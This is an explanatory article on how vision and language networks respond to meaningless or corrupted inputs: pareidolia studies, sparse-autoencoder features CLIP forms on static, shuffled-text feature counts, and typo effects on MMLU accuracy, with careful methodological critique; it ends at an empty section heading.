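# Structure that neural networks find in noise, and what it says about their inductive bias

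## What it means for a network to find structure in noise

A trained neural network returns an output for any input of the right size and format, even if the input contains nothing meaningful. Researchers have given networks random pixels, scrambled photographs, shuffled sentences and questions about pictures the networks were not shown. In many cases, the networks' internal activity and answers resembled those for ordinary inputs. Work on this effect is part of the study of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system favour some interpretations over others that fit the data equally well. When an input contains almost nothing to interpret, any structure found must come largely from the network or from the tools researchers use to examine it.

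Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, gave 1.3 million images of static to CLIP, a network that had learned to match pictures with captions from 1.4 billion examples. Each pixel was drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They built a dictionary of recurring internal patterns from the network's responses to the static alone, then showed it ordinary photographs to see which ones activated each pattern. One pattern from the sixth of CLIP's twelve layers responded most strongly to furry dogs. Another, from the ninth layer, responded to bookshelves and library aisles.

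### Pareidolia in people and in face detectors

A human analogue is pareidolia, the tendency to see faces, animals and other familiar things in clouds, stains or wood grain. Psychologists can induce it experimentally. In *Seeing Jesus in toast*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2014) led participants to believe that half the images in a series contained a face, then showed them only noise. Participants reported a face in 34% of the images. When asked to find letters instead, they reported them in 38%. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*, participants first trained on images of real faces that became harder to make out until the images contained none.

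Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, had earlier used the same design with 229 students, who each judged 480 noise images. The students reported faces on 32% of trials, or 39% after the researchers excluded those who missed easy faces in training or reported almost none afterwards. At the end, most said they were convinced that some of the images had contained faces. But the researchers had told them to report a face about half the time, so some of these reports may have been mere compliance. Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020), in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, checked this by telling a second group to report a face only if they had the impression one was really there. There was only weak evidence that this group reported fewer faces, so compliance may explain part of the effect but probably not all of it.

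The students' face reports also followed patterns in the noise. Rieth and colleagues correlated the brightness of each pixel with the face reports across all the images. With plain noise, the resulting map showed only scattered dark patches, but when the researchers drew an oval on every image, the map took on the rough layout of eyes, nose and mouth. The students had picked out chance arrangements that matched their expectations of a face. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) applies the same idea to artificial classifiers. When a classifier is given white noise, the average of the images it puts in one class approximates the template it uses for that class.

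People find things in noise even without a hint to look for faces. Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026), in *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, asked 81 people to let their imagination run free and draw whatever they saw. Participants found a median of nine things per image in five minutes, with no significant difference between white noise and photographs of nature. Man-made things made up about 28% of what they found in white noise and 15% of what they found in the photographs. One of the researchers told Lorenz-Meyer (2026), in *Why we see animals everywhere*, that "our brain never sees nothing". That slightly overstates the result, because participants were told to draw everything they could see for five minutes, which made it hard to answer "nothing".

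A detector can be good at finding human faces without showing much pareidolia. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected five thousand photographs of objects in which people see a face and ran RetinaFace, a leading detector trained on human faces, on them. It missed most of the faces. They then trained two versions of the detector, one built on MobileNet and the other on ResNet50, on various further kinds of image. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the marked faces and lower when it raises more false alarms.

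| Further training on | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Faces in objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |

Training on animal faces helped more than any other change except training on the target images themselves. Blurring the training pictures or adding noise to them made little difference. Hamilton and colleagues put the gain from animal faces at around half the gap between the control and the detector trained on faces in objects, which is right for ResNet50, but the figure for MobileNet is closer to 29%. They suggest that people see faces in objects partly because human vision also had to cope with animals. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not test it on people. Similarly, *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art object detectors fail to find the animals people see in clouds.

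Hamilton and colleagues also tried noise, filtered to different degrees of fineness. Fourteen people and the retrained detectors all found the most faces at a middling level. A simple model shows why. Suppose a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region of the image, and suppose each kind of feature turns up at random in any region at an average rate *r*. A region passes if it holds exactly one feature of the right kind, which has probability $re^{-r}$, and none of the other three kinds, which has probability $e^{-3r}$. All four regions have to pass, so

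$$P(\text{face}) = \left(re^{-r}\cdot e^{-3r}\right)^4 = r^4e^{-16r}.$$

This peaks at *r* = 1/4, where a region holds one feature on average. Smoother noise has too few features to make a face, and busier noise adds features that don't fit one. The static given to CLIP is finer than the finest noise in this experiment, and the blotchy images that Liu, Rieth and their colleagues used were much coarser. So it is unlikely that CLIP's dog pattern became active because some of the static happened to look like a dog.

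"Pareidolia-like" is therefore a fair description of the output, but it doesn't identify the cause. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, show that similar outputs can have different causes. They used the same photographs and asked vision-language models, which take a picture together with a written question, what kind of face each region showed. On 400 regions where people had seen an animal, a cartoon or some other non-human face, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" 59% of the time and Qwen2-VL 51%. When they cut each region into an 8-by-8 grid and shuffled the tiles, LLaVA-1.5's rate fell to 25%, while Qwen2-VL's rose to 59%. On a flat patch of the region's average colour, the rate was 0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 100% for Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-1.5's answer therefore depended on the face-like arrangement, while Qwen2-VL's was closer to a default.

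### Three kinds of meaningless input

These experiments mix inputs that are meaningless in different ways, and what a network can legitimately infer depends on what each input still carries.

A noise input is a random draw, such as the static given to CLIP. It depicts nothing, but its average brightness and contrast are nearly the same in every draw, and it has the same fine grain everywhere. A network can respond to these stable statistics. Some of the early-layer patterns that Suresh and colleagues found respond to dishrags and other very repetitive textures, which static resembles fairly literally.

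A shuffled input is a real image or text cut into pieces and put in random order. Every tile of a shuffled photograph keeps its colours and textures, and a tile may hold a whole eye. A shuffled text keeps all its words, so a reader can often tell that an article was about football without being able to say who won. Larger pieces preserve more of the original. Suresh and colleagues shuffled text in units from single words up to runs of 30 words, and at 30 words many sentences survive whole. An answer that names the right topic for a shuffled text is therefore an inference from real evidence.

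An input is absent when the prompt refers to something that is blank or was never supplied. The model still has the question, and its wording can suggest an answer. Chen and colleagues put their question to Qwen2-VL with no image attached. When the prompt described the answer options as kinds of face, the model answered "human" wherever that word stood in the list. When the prompt gave only the names of the options, the model chose whichever came last. An answer that describes an absent image as if the model had seen it is called a mirage response.

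All three are extreme cases of out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is input unlike the data a model learned from. Most OOD inputs are nothing like static. For example, a scan from an unfamiliar make of hospital machine is OOD but still has a correct reading. Meaningless inputs are convenient for experiments because they have no correct reading, so any specific content in the response must come from somewhere other than the input. How well a model's behaviour on static predicts its behaviour on the unfamiliar scan is a separate question, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

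### Looking inside the network

CLIP's image network and today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces, called patches for images and tokens for text, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something and adds the result to them. The running total is called the residual stream. In the version of CLIP that Suresh and colleagues studied, it holds 768 numbers per patch, and researchers can copy it after any layer.

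Single numbers in that list rarely mean anything to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that re-expresses the vector in terms of a large dictionary of directions, here 49,152 of them. It approximates a residual-stream vector **x** as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b},$$

where **d**ᵢ is one direction in the dictionary, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that direction is active (zero or more), and **b** is a constant offset. With so many directions to choose from, countless combinations would rebuild the vector about equally well. Training settles the choice by minimising

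$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(\mathbf{x})\|_1.$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the activations, so a direction stays active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The L0 is the number of directions with non-zero activation. A high L0 may mean that the network has used many concepts to process an input, or only that the dictionary fits an unfamiliar vector badly and needs more directions to rebuild it.

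Each direction is an SAE feature. Some authors call it a "concept", which assumes that the direction has a meaning. Researchers usually name a feature after the real inputs that activate it most, which is how a pattern found in noise came to be called a dog feature. The name is based on the feature's response to photographs, so on noise the same direction could be responding to something simpler that fur and random pixels share.

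Steering is a stronger test. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, replacing **x** with **x** + α**d**ᵢ, and checks whether the output changes in the way the feature's name implies. If adding the dog direction while the network processes a picture of something else makes it label the picture "dog", then later layers use that direction as the name implies. The feature may still have had no such influence when the input was static, since a researcher can choose α much larger than any activation that noise produces.

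### Architecture and learning

The bias that these tools detect can come from the network's architecture or from its training. Architectural bias is present even when the weights are random. For example, a vision transformer cuts every image into square patches, whatever the image shows. A learned prior is the bias the network acquires from its training data. Both affect how a trained CLIP processes static, so we can't tell from a dog feature in that experiment how much each contributed.

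The effects of architecture and training can be separated by holding one fixed. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained five networks with the same architecture on different combinations of face and object tasks. Only the network trained both to identify individual faces and to categorize objects relied on face-like features such as eyes when it classified objects as faces. With the architecture constant, that difference has to come from training, as does the effect of animal faces on RetinaFace. But neither result rules out a contribution from architecture, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found face-selective units in untrained networks.

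### Three claims that need separate evidence

Reports that a network "sees things in noise" tend to run together three claims.

One claim is that meaningful features become active inside the network. Evidence for this comes from measuring activations, and from checking that the features mean what their names suggest and that the same analysis would not find equally good features in a network with random weights. CLIP's dog and bookshelf features are relevant to this claim but not to the other two.

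Another is that the output is confident and specific. Even a confident, specific label is poor evidence on its own, because many tests force a choice. CLIP returns whichever category text matches an image best, however bad the match, and when Hamilton and colleagues counted faces in noise, they accepted any detection with a confidence above 10%. A free description is better evidence. When Chen and colleagues asked models only to describe flat patches of colour, Qwen2-VL described a person in all 20 patches, and LLaVA-1.5 described a wall.

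The claim that the model does not register that the input is meaningless is the hardest to establish, because it asserts that something is missing. People who see a face in an electrical outlet know that nobody is there, and a network may likewise carry a signal that its answer does not reflect. To support the claim, researchers have to look for such a signal in the activations and give the model a real opportunity to decline. Chen and colleagues' tests of CLIP show how easily a confident-looking answer can mislead. When the text for the last category was "none of the above", the smaller of their two CLIP models put 0.5% of the shuffled regions there and labelled most of the rest human. The researchers then rewrote the category texts so that the last one described actual non-face content, such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". On the same images, the same model then put 62% of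 the shuffled regions and 98% of the flat patches in that category.

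## Pure noise fed to a trained vision transformer

Suresh and colleagues found CLIP's dog and bookshelf features using sparse autoencoders trained only on the network's responses to static. They kept CLIP's weights frozen, so the network itself could not adapt to the static.

### From static to a dictionary

Each image was 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Suresh and colleagues drew every number from a standard Gaussian, clipped it at three standard deviations from zero, and rescaled the image to run from 0 to 1. With so many draws, practically every image contains values at both ends of the clipped range, so the rescaling almost always turns a clipped value *z* into (*z* + 3)/6. All 1.3 million images therefore have an average brightness of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.17.

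The experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts an image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Averaging over the 1,024 pixels in a patch removes most of the randomness. For example, the average level of red lies between 0.49 and 0.51 in about 95% of patches. From a distance, every image looks the same flat grey, and only the fine grain differs. CLIP also adds to each patch a learned vector for its position in the grid, which is the same for every image. So an SAE trained on these activations has two things to describe: the patch's position, and how the network's weights respond to small differences in grain.

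Suresh and colleagues trained one SAE for each of the 12 layers, taking about 35 minutes per SAE on a single graphics processor. Each SAE's dictionary has 64 times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions.

The sparsity penalty was very light, with a coefficient λ between 0.000001 and 0.00001, so a feature active at strength 1 added at most 0.00001 to the loss. A light penalty lets an SAE use many features at once, which makes each one less likely to represent anything specific. Companion SAEs trained on photographs averaged between 758 and 1,142 active features, depending on the layer, and the average exceeded the vector's 768 dimensions at every layer but one. Suresh and colleagues don't report these averages for the noise-trained SAEs, or how accurately those SAEs reconstructed the activations.

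### Semantic purity

To name the features, the researchers took a random sample from each dictionary and showed the network 50,000 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand labelled categories. They averaged each feature's activation over all the patches of a photograph and kept the 16 photographs with the highest averages. Then they passed the 16 labels through CLIP's text network, which turns each label into a vector **t**, and took the mean cosine similarity of those vectors. Written out over the 120 possible pairs, the semantic purity of a feature is

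$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{120}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{t}_i,\mathbf{t}_j).$$

Purity equals 1 when all 16 photographs have the same label. Suresh and colleagues count a feature as interpretable if its purity is at least 0.75, which they call a strict threshold.

Suppose ten of a feature's photographs show one breed of dog and six show another. There are 60 pairs of the same breed (45 + 15), each with a similarity of 1, and 60 mixed pairs. If the two breed names have a similarity of 0.8, the purity is (60 + 60 × 0.8)/120 = 0.9, and the feature passes easily. If the six photographs show bookcases instead, and "bookcase" has a similarity of 0.3 to the breed name, the purity is 0.65 and the feature fails. If that similarity is 0.5, the purity is exactly 0.75, and the feature counts as interpretable even though it mixes dogs with bookcases.

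How strict the threshold is therefore depends on how close together CLIP's text network puts unrelated labels. Suresh and colleagues don't report the purity of 16 photographs picked at random, which would be the obvious baseline.

Purity can also miss real regularities, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, usually for its main object. A feature for snow might pick out ski slopes, snowploughs and sled dogs, whose labels have little in common. Suresh and colleagues note that their counts omit any feature that fits no ImageNet category, and they expect a more varied set of photographs to raise the counts. A high purity score can also mislead, since a feature that responds only to a fine repetitive weave could have 16 dishrags at the top of its list and score a perfect 1.

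### Steerability

For the second measure, Suresh and colleagues apply steering to neutral photographs, which did not activate the feature. They call the feature steerable if adding its direction changes CLIP's top prediction to the most common label among the feature's own 16 photographs.

Steering is a stricter test than purity for two reasons. Purity measures only which photographs have high activation, while steering requires the direction to change the network's prediction. The new prediction must also be one particular label. ImageNet has well over a hundred dog breeds but no general category for dogs. A feature for dogs in general can therefore have high purity, because breed names resemble one another, and still fail to produce the one breed at the top of its list. Features that cover many breeds seem to be common. In an SAE that hugofry trained on a CLIP vision transformer with ordinary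 ImageNet photographs, the dog features also mixed breeds.

The test is less strict about the strength of the push, α, which the researchers chose by searching over a range of values. This matters most at the last layer, where CLIP rescales the final vector to a standard size before comparing it with text, so a large enough push leaves little in the vector except the added direction. Even a random direction would then move most images to some label. It would pass the test if that label also led its list of photographs, which should happen much more often than one time in a thousand because CLIP is trained to match pictures with text. Accidental agreement is less likely at an early layer, because the added direction still has to pass through most of the network.

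The closest comparison is *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), by some of the same researchers. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on photographs with the same architecture, CLIP ViT-B/32, and found that 10–15% of features in the deeper layers were steerable, including 1,322 of the 12,000 they tested at layer 11. But they measured steerability differently, by how narrowly a push concentrates CLIP's probabilities on a few words from a large vocabulary, whatever those words are. A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto *n* words scores 1/*n*, so an even split among ten unrelated words would roughly meet their cut-off of 0.10. The percentages therefore can't serve as a benchmark for the features found in noise.

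Joseph and colleagues also steered CLIP's individual neurons and found a similar proportion steerable as among SAE features. The SAE's advantage was its larger number of directions. In a sample from layer 11, these reached about 550 words of a 5,000-word vocabulary, compared with about 50 for neurons. If neurons are steerable about as often as SAE features, steerability is weak evidence that an SAE has found a direction of special importance to the network.

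### What the features respond to at each layer

Suresh and colleagues illustrate three features from each layer, starting with layer 3. They say the features at layers 1 and 2 are similar to those at layer 3.

| Layer | What activates the three example features |
|---|---|
| 3 | The last patch in each row; dishrags and other repetitive textures; water with birds in front |
| 4 | Hanging folds of fabric; mesh; grass |
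| 5 | Clouds and water; soft, clumped food such as mashed potato; printed text |
| 6 | Furry dogs; cheeseburgers and similar food; watermarks |
| 7 | Upright dogs; mountain peaks; crowds |
| 8 | Fingers holding things; dogs' ears; odometers |
| 9 | Glossy or metallic surfaces; snow; bookshelves |
| 10 | Birds of prey and owls; high landscapes; daisy-like flowers |
| 11 | Sharks; historic buildings and vaulted interiors; small and medium-sized furry dogs |
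| 12 | Jack-o'-lanterns; elephants; cat faces |

The early features match positions, such as the last patch in a row, and fine-grained textures, such as mesh and grass. Static has both, since it is fine-grained and patch positions are the same in every image. From layer 5, features start to match kinds of scenes and objects. By layer 12, one feature picks out elephants in any pose and against any background, and another picks out the faces of several cat breeds.

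The researchers chose these 30 examples, so it is hard to know how typical they are. Suresh and colleagues plot the share of features that pass each test at each layer but don't report the numbers. They describe "a very large portion" of the features as highly interpretable and "a non-negligible number" as steerable, particularly in the early and middle layers.

The steerable features in early layers are the best evidence that the network uses these directions as labelled, because steering at the last layer can succeed so easily. But the examples for early features are mostly textures. If a direction represents a fine weave, adding it across a photograph might well make CLIP classify the photograph as "dishrag". The direction would then have a real effect on the network's output, but it would also be a fairly literal response to static.

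Dogs appear at four of the ten layers in the table, possibly just because they are common in the test photographs. More than a tenth of those photographs show dogs, so a feature with only a slight preference for fur would have thousands of dog photographs to fill its top 16.

### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

An SAE begins training with random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If the features are really there in the activations, SAEs that start from different seeds should find much the same ones. Suresh and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on static and compared random samples of features from the two sets using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of concepts found in both sets by the number found in either:

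$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The index was 35% in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers. The measure is strict because every unmatched concept in either set lowers it. If the sets are the same size, the fraction of each set that has a match in the other is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), or about 52%, 25% and 40%.

Suresh and colleagues see a consistent core of concepts in these results, and three phases of processing. The early layers stay close to the statistics of the raw input, so few concepts are available. The middle layers represent a much wider range of possible meanings, which they call "conceptual wandering". The set is more stable in the later layers. As evidence, they note that the overlap is lowest at about the depth where shuffled photographs cause the largest increase in the number of active features.

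The low overlap between two SAEs trained with different seeds on activations from the same source shows that the activations can be broken down in more than one way. A frozen CLIP gives the same activations every time it receives the same image, and the seed changes only the SAE, so the low overlap need not involve any exploration inside CLIP.

SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different features even from meaningful data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on language models' activations on ordinary text, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% for the much larger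 Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features still had clear and accurate descriptions, such as abbreviated place names in legal citations, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may still depend on the seed.

Static should make the problem worse. When a patch enters CLIP, each of the 768 numbers in its vector is a weighted sum of 3,072 independent pixel values, plus a fixed amount for position. A sum of so many independent values is close to Gaussian. Suppose the resulting cloud of vectors were also perfectly round, with the same spread in every direction. Rotating the whole cloud by any rotation *R* would then leave it unchanged, and so would have no effect on the average loss of a dictionary *D* rotated in the same way:

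$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(RD)] = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(D)].$$

Every rotated copy of an optimal dictionary would be equally good, so which one the SAE learned would depend on the seed.

The real cloud is wider in some directions than in others. If **W** is the matrix of weights that CLIP applies to the pixels of a patch and σ² is the variance of those pixels, the spread of the vectors is σ²**WW**ᵀ. The static contributes only the scale factor σ², so the network's weights determine the cloud's shape. Noise can reveal something about a network because the input favours no direction, so any direction that stands out in the response comes from the network. The fixed position vectors add structure that is the same for every seed, which would help to explain why the overlap is highest in the early layers. But a network with random weights also has a **WW**ᵀ and position vectors, so finding structure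 here does not show that it came from training.

Features can still be informative when few of them recur across SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's responses to text and measured how often each feature reappeared. Most features came back in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. The unstable features from different seeds occupied much the same region of the activation space, but each SAE divided it differently. If CLIP's middle layers respond to static in the same way, the region could be a real property of the network even though "furry dog" comes from only one of many ways to divide it. Comparing the regions that the two sets of noise-trained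 features span would test this, but Suresh and colleagues compared only the features.

Instability alone doesn't explain why the overlap is lowest at layers 5 and 6. Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap across the middle layers of their language model and less at the first and last layers, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern for CLIP. Something about CLIP or about static may be responsible. But Suresh and colleagues also used different training settings for different layers, with learning rates differing by up to a factor of 100, and they describe their repeat SAEs as differing in settings as well as seeds. They trained only one SAE per layer on photographs. A second one with a different seed would have shown whether CLIP's middle layers give unstable dictionaries for photographs too.

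The percentages also depend on what counts as the same concept, and Suresh and colleagues don't give a rule. If two features match when they share an ImageNet label, some of the overlap is due to chance. Two samples that each covered a random quarter of the thousand categories would share about 62 of the roughly 438 they covered together, an index of 14%, the same as at layers 5 and 6. If features instead have to point in nearly the same direction, chance matches would be rare, but many true matches would be missed because a feature's partner in the other dictionary might not be in the sample. The index is therefore better for comparing layers than for estimating how many features are stable.

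### How much of the meaning comes from the noise

Suresh and colleagues found that an SAE trained only on static contains directions that sort photographs into recognisable groups, and that adding some of these directions to other photographs can change CLIP's answer. They conclude that transformers "ascribe distinct, coherent, and causally actionable concepts" to inputs with no meaning, which is broader than what they observed. Both tests use photographs, and neither compares the images of static that activate a dog feature with those that don't, or checks whether suppressing the feature changes CLIP's response to static.

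An arbitrary direction can also produce a recognisable group of photographs. Any direction ranks the 50,000 photographs from highest to lowest, and the top ones will often be alike because a trained network gives similar photographs similar vectors. In the late layers, photographs of the same category lie close together. Each category has 50 photographs, so the one furthest along a direction could supply most of the top 16. In the early layers, vectors mostly reflect texture, so the top 16 would share a texture. The progression from dishrags to elephants could therefore come from how CLIP arranges photographs at each depth, with no contribution from the static.

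Some features in the sample may never have activated on static. SAEs often contain dead features, which never activate on their training data, and in the companion SAEs trained on photographs, about half the features at layers 2 and 12 were dead. A feature that is dead on static can still respond to photographs and be labeled based on them. Suresh and colleagues don't report how many features were dead in the noise-trained SAEs or mention excluding them.

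The purity score has a further weakness because it uses CLIP twice. CLIP's image network groups the photographs, and its text network measures how similar their labels are. The two networks were trained together to agree, so where the image network confuses two categories, the text network may well place their names close together, which would make the score high. Human judges or an unrelated text model could rate the labels instead. The evaluation of steering is similarly circular, because it uses CLIP's own match between image and text to determine success.

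Suresh and colleagues introduced purity and steerability to rule out features that are artefacts of the SAE. That calls for a null control, but they report no run on an untrained network or with random directions in place of learned ones. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. That work used a different measure and text instead of images, so CLIP's features might have passed the same check, but without it we don't know how much CLIP's training contributes to them.

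Publicity for the work goes beyond the experiment. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute where most of the researchers work, compares the effect to a person seeing familiar shapes in clouds. It describes the features as things a large language model "imagines in pure noise inputs", but the experiment fed static only to CLIP's image network. Mila also says that noise activates a growing number of features, but that result comes from shuffled photographs and texts, which still contain real content.

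It is also unclear how far the result extends to other networks. Gohil, Sheng and Feng note in *ViSAEBench* that there is no standard protocol for comparing SAEs on vision models. They trained 60 SAEs on photographs, using five networks about the size of CLIP's, and found that the choice of network accounted for most of the variation in the results. Suresh and colleagues tested static of only one kind, on one network. Testing smoother noise, with the mix of coarse and fine detail found in photographs, would show how much the result depends on the static's unusually fine grain.

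Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their findings will carry over to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. They take the consistency of their results across several models as a sign that they will generalise. But their language-model experiments used real text, either intact or shuffled, so the result for pure noise comes from a single image network with fewer than 100 million parameters.

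## Scrambled images and text, and the count of active features

Researchers can compare a shuffled text or photograph with its original, which they can't do with static. In a second set of experiments, Suresh and colleagues trained an SAE for each layer on a network's responses to ordinary photographs or text. They then shuffled the inputs and counted the active features. In the text model, shuffling more than doubled the count at some layers, even though an input that makes less sense might be expected to activate fewer features. In the image model, the count rose by about 4% at one layer and hardly changed at the others.

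### Shuffled text

The language model was Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers and, like CLIP, a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each SAE had 24,576 features. Suresh and colleagues cut texts into runs of 1, 2, 6, 10 or 30 words and shuffled the runs. The table shows the L0, averaged over the tokens of each text and over all the texts.

| Layer | Ordinary text | 30-word runs shuffled | Single words shuffled | Change with single words |
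|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 30.2 | +3% |
| 2 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 16.2 | 0% |
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 | −1% |
| 4 | 21.4 | 21.1 | 24.8 | +16% |
| 5 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 31.6 | +42% |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 43.7 | +37% |
| 7 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 72.2 | +57% |
| 8 | 65.5 | 67.9 | 102.6 | +57% |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 149.0 | +121% |
| 10 | 49.1 | 53.1 | 100.5 | +105% |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 85.7 | +171% |
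| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 14.9 | +35% |

Shuffling barely changes the count of active features in the first three layers, probably because early layers mostly represent individual words, which shuffling leaves intact. At layer 9, shuffling single words raises the count by about 120%, while shuffling 30-word runs raises it by only 6%. The effect is strongest at layers 9 to 11 of 12 in this model, although Suresh and colleagues describe it as peaking in the middle layers. Less order does not always mean more features, since shuffling 30-word runs slightly lowers the count at the first five layers and at the last.

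At layer 9, the count is 130 when the researchers shuffle the text in pairs of words, 91 with runs of six and 80 with runs of ten. Keeping six words together removes about 70% of the rise, although the shuffled text makes little sense as a whole. The count at this layer therefore depends mainly on whether neighbouring words fit together, and much less on whether the whole text has a meaning.

### Shuffled images

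For photographs, the largest change was at layer 6 of CLIP. The average L0 there was 966 for intact photographs, 974 with 112-pixel tiles, 987 with 56-pixel tiles and 1,004 with 28-pixel tiles, a maximum increase of 38 features, or 3.9%. Every other layer changed by less than 1%, and layers 2 and 3 changed by less than a tenth of a feature.

These numbers are hard to interpret as counts of concepts. Each is an average per patch, and nobody would list 966 concepts in a patch 32 pixels wide. Also, if a dictionary can rebuild the vector's 768 numbers exactly by adding up directions with positive weights, it can always do so with 768 directions or fewer. At least 236 of the 1,004 active features are therefore unnecessary for describing the vector. Training barely penalized the SAE for keeping them active, because λ at this layer was only 0.00000001.

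Artificial edges between the shuffled tiles may also account for some of the increase. CLIP's patches are 32 pixels wide and the smallest tiles are 28, so each of the 49 patches contains parts of four tiles and the edges where they meet. Only 33 patches contain such edges with 56-pixel tiles, and 13 with 112-pixel tiles. The rise in L0 shrinks in a similar way, from 38 features to 21 and then 8. The edges, rather than the loss of global order, could therefore account for all the extra features. Shuffling tiles that match CLIP's patches would test this, because no patch would then contain an artificial edge.

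Suresh and colleagues also tested whether the count predicts CLIP's mistakes. A simple classifier given only each photograph's L0 at layer 6 was slightly better than chance at predicting whether CLIP would mislabel it. Its AUC was 0.65 for intact photographs and 0.61 for shuffled ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A second model that used the pattern of active features did no better. If the extra features were misleading concepts, one would expect knowing which ones were active to help, although 9,000 photographs may be too few to learn which of 49,152 features matter.

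### Typos and exam questions

Typos are a milder disturbance because they usually leave a text readable. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2, with eight layers and 25 million parameters, on simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain almost no typos, so any typo is unfamiliar to the model. The model reads one character at a time, which avoids a problem with most language models, where a typo changes how a word is split into tokens and that change alone could alter the number of active features.

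The researchers introduced typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with nearby ones on the keyboard, or changing capitalisation. As the share of words with a typo rose from zero to 100%, the number of active features at layer 6 increased almost linearly, by nearly 30% in total.

Here, the researchers counted the different features that became active anywhere in a passage, whereas the L0 in the shuffling experiments was an average per token. Suppose each of 100 characters activates ten features. The L0 is ten, but the passage has only ten different features if they are always the same ones, and 1,000 if they never repeat. Typos put unusual letter combinations in different places, so they may increase the number of different features in a passage without activating more at any one character. The 30% for typos and the 120% for shuffled words are therefore not comparable.

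Suresh and colleagues then put typos into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. They gave these questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, and used an existing SAE to examine layer 19 of 32. The number of active features rose again, by up to 10.2% on MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to avoid questions that may have appeared in training data. Llama's training data probably contained many typos, which could explain why the rise is smaller than in the small GPT-2. But Llama uses ordinary tokens, so some of the rise may come from misspelled words being split into more tokens.

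Accuracy fell at the same time. With typos in only 5% of the words, Llama's score on MMLU dropped from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini dropped from 82.1% to 74.9%, and to 68.8% with typos in 75% of the words. GPT-5-thinking-nano dropped from 91.3% to 86.5% at the 5% level, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos. The researchers tested the two OpenAI models in August 2025 and call them frontier models, but both were small, cheap versions at the time. The results don't show how much typos would affect today's strongest systems.

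Llama's drop on MMLU is surprisingly large. On MMLU-CF, it lost less than half as much, falling from 53.7% to 46.3%, even though 75% of the words had typos, fifteen times the rate on MMLU. This may be because Llama had partly memorised MMLU and the typos disrupted its recall. Suresh and colleagues ran MMLU-CF to rule out memorisation as the whole explanation, and scores fell there too, but the size of the loss depends on the test. Accuracy and the feature count both change as typos increase, but this doesn't show that the extra features cause the errors.

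An experiment with speech transcripts comes closer to testing causation. Researchers fine-tuned Llama so that its layer-19 features on transcripts full of recognition errors moved towards the average for clean versions of the same passages. It then answered 58.3% of questions about the error-filled transcripts exactly right, up from 49.5%, but its score on clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap between the two shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from something that helped with both kinds of text, such as practice with this type of passage, rather than from removing features that the errors had activated.

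### Measurements that seem to disagree

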